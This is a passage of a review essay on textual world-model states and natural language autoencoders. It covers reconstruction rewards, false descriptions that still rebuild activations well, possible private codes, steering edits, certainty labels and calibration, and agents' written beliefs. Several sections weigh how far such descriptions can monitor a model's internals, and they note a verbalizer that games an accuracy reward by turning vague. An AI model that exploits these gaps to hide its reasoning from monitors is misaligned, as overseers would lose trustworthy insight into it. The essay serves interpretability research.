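The translations were also good enough to train an agent. In a small grid world, Barker and Leonetti rewarded an agent for reaching predicted states whose translation matched a goal, such as going to the red key. After 100 rounds of training, the agent reached all four tested goals on every attempt in the real environment.

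However, the test compares the translation with the world instead of with the state. Suppose the key is in the drawer, but the world model predicts that it is in the box. An exact translation of that state would get a low score, while a translator that ignored the state and wrote "drawer", because keys are usually in drawers, would get a high one. Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that when a translation doesn't match the outcome, they can't tell whether the world model or the translator was wrong.

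### Describing numbers and rebuilding them

Somniloquy needs a narrator that can describe the state correctly. No such narrator exists for the inside of a large language model, where each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word fragment in the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a way to train a translator without correct descriptions (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

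A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation and describes it in English. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original and ĥ the rebuilt version, the verbalizer's basic reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², so it earns more when the two are closer. The reconstructor learns at the same time to reduce the distance. The success of the pair is

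reconstruction score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

This is much like strict mediation, except that the text is used to reconstruct an activation instead of an observation. The reconstructor depends on the text, as Gao and colleagues' decoder does. But the language model under study never receives the text and keeps computing with its original numbers.

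The reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so two additions keep it in English. The first is a warm start, in which Claude reads snippets of text and writes notes on what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these notes from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the notes. In some early runs without this step, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction score rose. The second is a drift penalty, which keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. Reconstruction scores were typically between 0.3 and 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

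Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for private codes by rewriting the descriptions before the reconstructor received them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Translation is probably a stricter test than paraphrase, because a private meaning attached to an English word may be lost in French.

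The descriptions have helped researchers find faulty training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker. That led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

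Many individual statements were false, though. For a text about Korean historical records, one description referred to a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, while the writing got worse. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues therefore recommend looking for themes that recur across several descriptions and confirming them by other methods.

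### False notes that rebuild well

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tested how much the result depends on the notes Claude writes for the warm start. They trained one autoencoder on normal notes and another on notes Claude had tried to make entirely false. For example, Claude wrote that the craft in an advertisement for a Latin American textile art workshop came from Portuguese fishing villages. A language model then judged whether the claims in the trained autoencoders' descriptions were plausible, meaning true of the original text.

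| Notes used in the warm start | Reconstruction score, before and after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61, 0.70 | 21%, 7.6% |
| False | 0.33, 0.68 | 0.08%, 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99 percent of its claims were implausible. This result is close to an example of the recoding argument, in which false text supports the same predictions as true text.

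Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. The first is that a small amount of true text may account for most of the score. The descriptions usually end with a paragraph about the last word of the text, and Claude nearly always quoted that word correctly, even in the false notes. An autoencoder trained on only those closing paragraphs scored 0.67. The second is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages for texts about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor could learn to infer the crafts from the villages. Such a private code would have come from the warm start instead of developing later.

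Reinforcement learning did remove some false material. In another run, Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every note, and the sentence vanished from the descriptions within 100 rounds of training. Because it was the same for every activation, it used up some of the 150 allowed tokens without giving the reconstructor any information. Training would not remove a false sentence for this reason if the sentence helped the reconstructor.

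These results come from one small, fairly old model and a small set of documents. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was more truthful, with 64 percent of its claims about themes and 24 percent of its claims about details judged plausible. But its reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than either of Zhang and Turner's.

### Useful and unreliable at once

A description of a text may help someone answer questions about the text even if most of the description is false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured usefulness, truth and writing quality separately. They used the same language model to judge all three, but gave it different material for each.

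The utility judge receives a description and a question, but not the original text. It must identify properties of the text such as its topic or tense, choose the true continuation from ten candidates, or predict whether the model answered a request, refused it or asked for clarification. The source-support judge receives the text and the description, splits the description into claims, and decides whether the text supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither. The writing judge receives only the description and counts defects such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and repetition.

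One example shows why a single score would be misleading. In the source, Jonn Hart is a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell is the real name. The description mentions a person's "actual full name" but gives it as Kristopher Ellis, then offers two other wrong names. The description would help a judge work out what the text was about, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know the name.

Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. The descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. To check that they contained more than the general topic, the researchers paired similar texts that gave different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description of the right text raised the probability the judge gave the correct answer by an average factor of about 1.2 to 1.3 at the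 start of reinforcement learning, and 1.4 to 1.6 later. A description of the other text lowered that probability by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 at the start and 2.5 to 6.4 later. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from the larger drop caused by the wrong description. This is still evidence that the descriptions became more specific, but the gain for someone with the right description was modest.

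Unsupported claims and writing defects also increased. Lek and colleagues combined the two into an index, and its correlation with the reconstruction score during training was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues leave open whether reconstruction can improve without an increase in these problems.

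The finished systems have the same strengths and weaknesses. For four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the assertions. These figures exclude claims about the model's internal computation, which the text can't confirm or refute. Yet the utility judge correctly answered 79 to 86 percent of the questions about properties of the text, and chose the right continuation at least 96 percent of the time.

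### Rewarding partial information

Lek and colleagues also found that the usual reward gives no credit for some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and always has length 1. A description reveals only that it is horizontal. This rules out half of the possibilities, but the reconstructor has to name one direction, and the average of right and left is zero. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible average error is

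2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Since μ is zero both with and without the word "horizontal", the best error is 2 in both cases and the verbalizer earns nothing for including the word.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise with the help of the description. Suppose the true direction is right and the noisy version lies between right and up. Without a description, the best guess is a compromise between the two. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so the guess moves towards the true direction. The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor does across many noise levels. In this example, "horizontal" provides about one bit of information, the amount gained by narrowing four equally likely possibilities to two.

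The next table compares the two kinds of training. Each cell gives the ordinary reward first and Flow-NLA second.

| Model | Questions about the text answered correctly | Assertions unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7%, 80.3% | 83.7%, 71.9% | 1.63, 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2%, 83.8% | 77.8%, 60.8% | 1.38, 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5%, 78.4% | 81.3%, 72.8% | 1.50, 0.75 |

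Flow-NLA kept nearly all of the useful information and reduced the faults, but most of its assertions still lacked support. Its reward also comes from rebuilding the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that this reward can still favour unsupported wording.

### Abilities that fade

More training doesn't always make the descriptions more informative either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked several abilities while training autoencoders for the model Qwen3-8B. All the abilities improved in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400 rounds, some kept improving but two declined, even though reconstruction was still getting better.

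One was the ability to reveal how the model had solved a mathematics problem when it had to answer without written working, and the other was the ability to indicate when a passage from a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information may do little to help rebuild the activation. Because a description has limited space, training may replace this information with something that helps more.

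Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging the age of a passage, or the native language of an essay's writer, from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. This held for almost all of the 32 ways of asking that the researchers tried.

They also tried rewarding accuracy directly. For the last 50 rounds, Claude compared each description with the preceding text and several continuations the model might write, then scored its accuracy from 1 to 9. This score accounted for half of the variation in the reward. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and the only clear drawback was that the descriptions became less likely to mention a concept the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

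A verbalizer given a similar reward throughout training learned to avoid errors by being vague. One source text was a notice about a Korean-language event, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary autoencoder placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The one rewarded for accuracy from the beginning described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university, which is true but leaves out most of what a reader would want to know. This happened even though the judge's instructions warned against giving credit for vague statements.

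### Identifying a state and explaining it

All of these studies check claims about the text the model was reading, but people who audit a model usually want to know what it is trying to do. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score can't test claims of that kind. They imagine a description which says that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is "the model deciding to soften bad news". The listed words identify the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The claim about softening bad news explains what the state does, but it can affect the reward only by changing how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. A false explanation that changed the activation in the same way would receive the same reward.

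Some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results fit this argument. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on the right subject also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one, as expected if the reconstructor responds to closeness instead of truth.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a description that identifies a state also describes it correctly. The reconstructor turned each description and its rivals back into activations, and the text whose activation was closer to the original won. The right description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat copies of itself with a single claim altered only 60.2 percent of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance. The second comparison assumes that the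 unaltered claim was true. Lek and colleagues found that 93 percent of the assertions from Anthropic's released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder were unsupported or contradicted, so the test may sometimes have compared one false claim with another.

The best evidence on the other side comes from experiments in which changing a description changed what the model did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and grabs it. The description of the model's activation at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrot" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" in the description. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's real activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model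 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time, and some of the endings were garbled.

In the other experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed the description to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, and added the resulting difference to the activation. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit didn't contain the answer it produced. However, the setting was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through the public version of the model.

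Šekrst and Geld reply that these edits show only that the words correspond to states that influence behaviour. The edited state might be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give even numbers, and the same edit could change the answer in all three cases. Their objection seems right, but the experiments rule out some private codes. If the verbalizer and the reconstructor had swapped the meanings of "rewarded" and "penalized", the edit would have had the opposite of the effect its wording implied.

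The two sides partly agree. Šekrst and Geld recommend almost the same procedure as a test. A researcher would change an explanatory claim and check whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the claim remains unverified. Otherwise, the researcher would apply the difference to the model and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise treat untested descriptions as hypotheses. Readers may trust an untested sentence as much as a tested one, because both are in fluent English.

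### States that are text from the start

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Gao and colleagues' states, because the text is itself the working state. Also, a line such as in(key, box) describes where a key is, not what the model intends, and anyone with the game's records can check it.

Gao and colleagues don't reward truth either, so their reward has the same weakness. Zhang and Turner's false notes show that false text can earn a high reward, even when a drift penalty keeps the writing fluent.

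The gap is probably smaller for textual states, because their reward gives less credit for near misses. An activation is a point in space, so a description that names the wrong Korean chronicle can still bring the reconstructor close to the target. Observation F1 gives no credit for placing a key in the wrong container. But the stricter reward helps only with facts that the next observation reveals, and not with statements such as fried(cookbook).

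A simulator would make it easy to add a reward for truth, since a program, rather than a language model, could check each line against the records. But Bazzani and Mossing's vague descriptions suggest that a model rewarded only for avoiding false statements could write at(P, kitchen) and nothing else. So the reward would also have to count how many of the needed facts the state contains, including those needed several steps later.

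## Can a textual state say how sure the model is?

A textual state can express uncertainty if its format allows words such as "probably", numbers, or a list of alternatives. Most formats allow none of these. Certainty labels on separate facts help, but they can't record how the facts depend on one another, and people and models sometimes interpret the same label as different probabilities.

### A guess written as a fact

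In the servant example, the key is in the drawer with probability 0.729 and otherwise in the box, but Gao and colleagues' format makes the encoder pick one container. During training it samples its text, and a well-informed encoder might write in(key, drawer) 73 percent of the time and in(key, box) the other 27 percent. The uncertainty then lies in how often the encoder writes each line, which a person looking at one state can't see. Someone who opened the container named in that state would find the key with probability 0.729² + 0.271², or about 60 percent. (As the heads-and-tails example showed, sampling can also lose information that the decoder needs.)

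The model doesn't sample during evaluation, so the state would name the drawer every time. That guess would be right 73 percent of the time, but the text would never mention the box.

The reward encourages this, because observation F1 favours the single best guess and gives no credit for expressing uncertainty. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes the same fault in the memory systems of language-model agents, which store conclusions drawn from uncertain observations as if they were established facts.

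### Claims with certainty labels

Agent-BRACE, a training method from May 2026, expresses uncertainty in words. Its belief model, a language model, writes a list of short claims about a text game, and every claim must include one of seven certainty labels.

| Label | When the belief model should use it |
|---|---|
| confirmed (or certain) | The player has just observed it |
| almost certain | The player observed it earlier and nothing has contradicted it |
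| probable | It follows from the goal or from a strong pattern |
| possible | The player hasn't been there, but the context suggests it |
| unlikely | The player has looked nearby and found nothing to support it |
| doubtful | Some evidence contradicts it |
| unknown | There is no evidence |

At each step the belief model writes a new list from the goal, its previous list and the latest observation, so a false claim can persist from one list to the next. A second language model, the policy, chooses an action from the list and doesn't receive the full history. The results of Agent-BRACE show whether the labels help an agent act. Agent-BRACE doesn't predict observations, so it doesn't test whether the labels improve a world model's predictions.

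The belief model first learns to imitate lists written by GPT-5.4 mini. Reinforcement learning then trains it together with the policy, which is rewarded for completing the game. The belief model's reward is the average of four scores, or zero if the format is invalid. The scores measure whether the list adds new facts and drops contradicted ones, whether its claims are true, how evenly the belief model uses the seven labels, and whether the agent succeeds. Another language model judges truth by comparing the claims with the game's records, and gives half credit to a true claim with a badly chosen label.

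The reward for using labels evenly is questionable, because a player who has just seen everything in the list should mark every claim "confirmed". In one published example, the player is in a pantry looking at an empty shelf, yet the claim that the shelf is there is labelled "probable", possibly because of this reward.

The designers trained Agent-BRACE on games about fetching an object through locked doors and closed containers, then tested it on 200 harder games of that type, 200 treasure hunts and 200 cooking games. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it solved 14.5 percentage points more games than the strongest alternative trained by reinforcement learning. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the lead was 5.3 points. But with the larger model, an agent that worked from the raw history solved more of the cooking games, 76 percent against 69 percent for Agent-BRACE.

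The next table shows what happened to the average share of games solved when the designers removed parts of the method.

| Version | 3 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only "confirmed" and "unknown" as labels | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Seven labels, but the belief model is not trained | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Summary without labels, also not trained | 39.4% | 45.3% |

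The graded labels added 4.5 points for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. The much bigger drop in the last row is partly due to the lack of training, so comparing with the row above it is fairer and gives a difference of 11 or 12 points.

*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) later compared Agent-BRACE with PABU, a method whose text summary records only the most likely situation. On simulated household tasks, Agent-BRACE succeeded 30.5 percent of the time and PABU 86.5 percent. The Agent-BRACE paper had reported the opposite order in its text games, with Agent-BRACE at 79.3 percent and PABU at 62.7. The two methods also train the agent differently, so neither result isolates the effect of the labels, but an agent can evidently do well without them.

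### Scoring the labels

The designers also checked whether the labels were right, using the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. To apply the formula to words, the designers counted "confirmed" as 1, "probable" as 0.75, "possible" as 0.5, "doubtful" as 0.25 and "unknown" as 0. A "probable" claim therefore adds 0.0625 if it is true and 0.5625 if it is false. A language model again labelled the claims as true or false.

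The score fell from 0.40 at the start of an episode to just under 0.28 by step 14. These scores are above the chance level of 0.25, although the paper describes them as below it.

Part of the problem is that the conversion gives claims marked "unknown" a probability of 0, which means certainly false, although "unknown" is supposed to mean that there is no evidence. The judge found that 68 percent of these claims were true in the first few steps, and 54 percent in later ones. At 54 percent, their average squared error is 0.54, but it would be only 0.25 if "unknown" counted as 0.5. Some of these claims can't sensibly have a probability at all. For example, "The location of the cookbook is unknown" gives no location that could be right or wrong.

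The fall during an episode could also come entirely from the player having seen more of the game, with no better judgement about what the player hadn't seen. The share of claims marked "confirmed" rose from 21 to 52 percent, and at least 95 percent of those claims were true. If "confirmed" claims scored 0.05 throughout, the other claims must have averaged about 0.49 at the start. If those other claims had stayed at 0.49, the growing share of "confirmed" claims would alone have brought the overall score down to 0.26.

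### The drawer or the chest

Even perfectly chosen labels on separate claims don't show how the claims depend on each other. Suppose the player knows that the key is in either the drawer or the chest, and that both are equally likely. A list of separate claims would give each place an even chance of holding a key. Both claims are correct, but a reader or decoder that treats them as independent will wrongly infer a one-in-four chance that both places hold a key and a one-in-four chance that neither does.

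| Where there is a key | True probability | Probability if the claims are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer only | 50% | 25% |
| Chest only | 50% | 25% |
| Both | 0% | 25% |
| Neither | 0% | 25% |

The mistake matters once the player opens the drawer and finds it empty. The key must now be in the chest, but the independent claims still put the chance of finding it there at 50 percent. A one-step test would miss this error because the claims are correct about the 50 percent chance of finding the key in whichever container the player opens first.

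A reader can resolve this case with common sense. There is only one key, so it can't be in both places, and the two probabilities add up to 1, so it must be in one of them. If the list instead called both locations "possible", without exact numbers, the key might be somewhere else. Common sense also doesn't help when the link is specific to one game. If a guard always stands in the room where the key is, separate claims about the guard and the key can each have the right probability without showing that the two are always in the same room.

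### Stating the alternatives

A state could record the missing link in several ways.

| Remedy | How it would look | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence | "The key is in the drawer or the chest, but not both." | The model may leave out an alternative or invent one |
| Several complete states | State A (weight 0.5) has in(key, drawer), and state B (weight 0.5) has in(key, chest) | The number of states grows quickly |
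| A number on each fact | in(key, drawer): 0.5, in(key, chest): 0.5 | The link between the facts is still missing |

A sentence is the easiest statement of uncertainty to read, but a language model may not describe its own uncertainty correctly. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, compared models' summaries of what they might answer with the answers they gave when asked the same question many times. On 46 percent of questions, one 72-billion-parameter model's most probable answer left out alternatives that the model gave when asked repeatedly. When the model was asked to think through the options and summarise them, 36 percent of questions got a summary with several possibilities even though the model's repeated answers all agreed.

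Sampling 10 or 20 answers and then having the model summarise them did work. In the servant example, an encoder could likewise draw 20 states and report that the key is in the drawer in about 15 of them and in the box in 5. This takes much more computation, and it describes the model's uncertainty, which may differ from the uncertainty that the history justifies.

A list of complete states can represent any link between facts. In *Tru-POMDP* (2025), a planning system for household robots, a language model proposes weighted combinations of objects and locations, and a program removes those that a new observation rules out. In the drawer-and-chest example, finding the drawer empty would remove state A and leave state B with a weight of 1. But covering ten independent either-or questions would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete states, when ten sentences would be enough.

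In *LAMB*, Ding and colleagues reduce the repetition by storing what all the alternatives share once, and then only how each alternative differs. Their method succeeded on 92.5 percent of the household tasks, but it uses vectors that people can't read. The same layout could work in text, with a list of settled facts followed by a few weighted alternatives, but *LAMB*'s results don't show how well a text version would perform.

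Numbers are more precise than words, and an ordinary program can update them. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a program outside the language model calculates the exact belief state, and the language model only uses it to choose actions. The program must be given the probabilities of each event and observation in advance, which is realistic for a small puzzle but not for most environments. Attaching the numbers to whole alternatives instead of single facts also preserves the link between the drawer and the chest.

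### What "possible" means to a reader

People interpret probability words differently, so a reader may misjudge how sure the model is. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) describes a survey by Sherman Kent in which 23 intelligence officers gave differing numbers for the probability phrases in their own reports. The word "possible" is especially vague. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people have used or understood it to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. People also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. A reader may therefore think "It is possible that the gas is on" more likely than "It is possible that the lamp is on", even if the model assigned both the same probability.

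Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys and compared the answers with the combined results of 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people for most of the rest. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 percent for the models and 37 for people. Agent-BRACE's conversion, which counts "possible" as 50 percent, is close to the models' figure, but an average human reader would think the claim less likely than that. The human figure is an average of divided answers, with some people placing "possible" near zero and others near 50.

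Even when a word has an agreed meaning in isolation, a model may use it differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a table of the numbers that people assign to 115 expressions, then used it to convert the hedges in models' answers into probabilities. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the converted hedges helped predict which answers were correct. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics, they did worse than chance.

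Duan and colleagues address this by building a separate table for each model, based on how often its answers are right when it uses each expression. Someone with a simulator's records could do the same for a textual state and print the result beside the text, for example "probable (true 82 percent of the time)". Readers would not have to guess what each expression means, though the figures could go out of date whenever the model is retrained.

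### From label to action

A confidence label can be accurate and still have no effect on what the model does. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or decline. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining scored zero. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 91 percent for λ = 10 and 99 percent for λ = 100. The models almost never declined, however high the penalty. GPT-5 nano's stated confidence on a very hard exam averaged 51 percent, but under penalties of 10 or more its choices were consistent with its stated confidence only 19 percent of the time. A simple program that applied the rule to the models' stated confidence scored better than the models.

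Stronger models state probabilities that are more consistent with their decisions and other answers. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. The decisions contained some information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities lacked, but for the best models there was only a little of it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a range of models in medicine, a game of hidden roles and social science, asking 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers over 90 percent as well as all the remaining responses together did. Weaker models were less predictable, and often acted only at a higher probability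 when the question described the action as a bet.

In those experiments the models could still see all the evidence when they decided, so they could ignore their stated probabilities. Agent-BRACE's policy depends much more on the labels, and it performs worse with only two of them, which suggests that it uses the finer grades. But because the two models train together, the policy could learn that "unknown" claims are true more than half the time and act accordingly, while a person would give the word its ordinary meaning.

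Under strict mediation, a researcher could test whether the decoder uses a stated probability by editing it and sampling many predictions. If the state gives a 73 percent chance that the key is in the drawer, about 73 of 100 sampled predictions for "open drawer" should include the key. Changing the figure to 20 percent should reduce the count to about 20. If the count stays near 73, the decoder is getting its probability from something other than the stated figure.

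## Can a reader find and correct a mistake in the state?

Readers can find many mistakes in a textual state, though often only by comparing it with the history. It is less certain that correcting the text also corrects the predictions. The most direct test on a world model inserted a false fact rather than a true correction, and its main result has two possible explanations with opposite implications for readers.

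### An agent that works from its own notes

In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) built an agent that acts only on a written summary of what it has learned, which they call a belief. One of their tests was Wordle, in which a player has six guesses to find a five-letter word. After each guess, the player learns which letters are in the right place, which belong elsewhere in the word, and which aren't in it.

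Each turn takes two calls to a language model. In the first, the model receives the rules, its previous belief, the latest guess and the feedback, and writes a new belief. In the second, it receives only the rules and the new belief, and chooses the next guess. The table below summarises one turn of a game whose secret word is GUARD.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Previous belief | C, O, N and Y are not in the word. R is, but not in second place. |
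| Guess | STARE |
| Feedback | S, T and E are not in the word. A and R are in the right places. |
| New belief | C, O, N, Y, S, T and E are not in the word. A is third and R is fourth. |

Anyone who knows the rules can check this update letter by letter.

Mistakes can last longer in this design than in the one used by Gao and colleagues. Their encoder rereads the whole history each time it writes a state, so it may correct an error from the previous step. ABBEL's model works from its previous belief instead of the full history, so an error can persist until new feedback contradicts it. A person's correction to the belief should also persist, because the model would write its next belief from the corrected version. Gao and colleagues' encoder would never receive the correction and could repeat the mistake in the next state.

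Lidayan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on six tasks, with 40 rounds of each. The tasks were Wordle, Mastermind (finding a four-digit code), Twenty Questions, guessing a city, solving a murder and diagnosing a customer's technical problem. In most tasks, Gemini did at least as well with its beliefs as with the full history. The DeepSeek models' performance usually dropped more when their beliefs replaced the history.

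### Mistakes that show in the text

Lidayan and colleagues read what the agents had written to find out why the agents failed. They found three kinds of mistake, and a reader needs something different to notice each kind.

| Mistake | Example | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong update | The model assumes that a code can't repeat a digit | The rules, the previous belief and the latest feedback |
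| Invented memory | The model recalls feedback that the agent never received | The complete history |
| Unrecorded answer | A customer replies "I'm not sure", the belief stays the same, and the agent repeats its question | The latest exchange |

An invented memory is the hardest mistake to notice because it looks just like a real memory. The agent can't check it against the history, which it no longer has. Later feedback may reveal the error, but by then the agent may have wasted guesses that it can't get back.

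Even an obvious mistake can be hard to trace. In one round of Twenty Questions, the answer was "waistcoat". After 15 questions, Gemini's belief described a short-sleeved formal shirt worn with a tuxedo, and DeepSeek R1's described a strapless bridal garment. Both descriptions are clear, and anyone who knows the answer can see they are wrong. But the text doesn't show whether the model misunderstood a reply or the reply was wrong.

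Gemini listed 15 numbered facts, including "It has short sleeves", so a reader with the transcript could look for the reply behind each one. DeepSeek R1 combined replies and guesses in one dense paragraph. Its belief was shorter, but a reader would find it harder to trace the source of the bridal garment. Gemini's beliefs in this game grew with every question, so a reader who wants traceable facts may have to accept a longer state.

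Keeping the history makes checking easier. In one version of the experiment, the agent received both its belief and the full history. DeepSeek R1 had written that a Wordle answer ended in ART. It then checked the position of the T against the feedback on its earlier guesses, SPOIL and STARE, and confirmed by elimination that T had to come last. Lidayan and colleagues count this as wasted effort because the belief was already correct. But the same check would have exposed an invented memory, so a person checking a textual state should have the history too, even if the decoder must not have it.

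Lidayan and colleagues describe the beliefs from all three models as "human-understandable", based on their own reading of the text. They knew the tasks well and did not test whether other people could restate the beliefs or find errors in them.

### Rewarding correct beliefs

Lidayan and colleagues also trained a model to write better beliefs, using a method they call belief grading. They tried it on Combination Lock, a version of Wordle with a three-character code, where a program can work out from the feedback exactly which codes are still possible. A second language model converts each written belief into a list of possible characters for each position. The belief earns a reward of 1 if it matches the correct answer exactly and 0 otherwise.

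Training compares pairs of beliefs written from the same previous belief and feedback, and rewards the better one. Grading stops after the first wrong belief in a game, so that the model isn't penalised for errors it inherited. On a test that used letters instead of the digits used in training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way did about 20 percent better than one trained with the full history. Without grading, the agent caught up with the full-history agents but took more guesses to find the code than with grading.

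Exact matching also discourages vagueness, which Bazzani and Mossing encountered when they rewarded descriptions of activations for accuracy. A belief scores 0 if it keeps a character that the feedback has ruled out or removes one that is still possible. However, a separate list for each position can't record that a 7 must be in second or third place, just as separate claims couldn't record that the key was in the drawer or the chest.

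Few tasks have an exact answer to compare the agent's beliefs with. For a programming task in which the agent questions a simulated user, Lidayan and colleagues instead rewarded beliefs that helped the model predict the user's latest message. After 50 rounds of training, the agent's code passed 45.6 percent of the tests, compared with 38.4 percent when its beliefs weren't graded. After 100 rounds the advantage had disappeared. A false belief can earn this reward if it contains enough clues to the message. Testing a description by rebuilding the activation from it has the same weakness.

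### Small edits instead of whole states

Beliefs in ABBEL describe what the agent has already learned. A world model also has to write states for a future that hasn't happened, and a mistake may enter at any step along the way. The long-horizon model that Wang and colleagues published in October 2026 makes such mistakes easier to locate. It receives the starting state and the whole list of planned actions, then writes a small edit for each action in a single call. An ordinary program applies the edits in order and copies everything else. For the walk back to the study, the edits might be:

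| Action | Edit |
|---|---|
| go west | player location: kitchen |
| go west | player location: hall |
| go west | player location: study |
| open drawer | drawer in study: open |

The program can reconstruct the complete state after any of these actions. During training, the model predicts an observation from each intermediate state and gets a reward based on how well the prediction matches the real observation. A wrong edit can therefore lower the reward at the step where it occurs, as well as at the end.

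A person reading the edits has four short lines to check instead of four complete lists. But a missing edit leaves no trace in this format. If a plant dies because nobody watered it and the model fails to write that change, the reader can notice the mistake only by knowing that the plant should have died.

Correcting an intermediate state also requires running the model again from the corrected state with the remaining actions, because the model writes all its edits in one call and never receives the reconstructed states. If a reader only changed the player's location after the second action, the program could carry the new value forward, but the model would have written the later edits without it.

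Wang and colleagues compared this model with a recursive one, which writes a new state after each action and uses it as the input for the next. In ScienceWorld, they measured the overlap between predicted and real facts. They also used a business simulation by Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, where an agent runs a software company that starts with $1 million in cash. There, the score depends on the relative error in four figures, namely cash, individual subscribers, enterprise seats and open issues:

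score = 100 × (1 − average of min(1, |predicted − true| / max(100, |true|)))

| Environment | Steps ahead | Recursive model | Model that writes edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 1 | 93.3 | 96.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 10 | 85.4 | 89.4 |
| CEO-Bench | 1 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| CEO-Bench | 10 | 72.2 | 81.7 |

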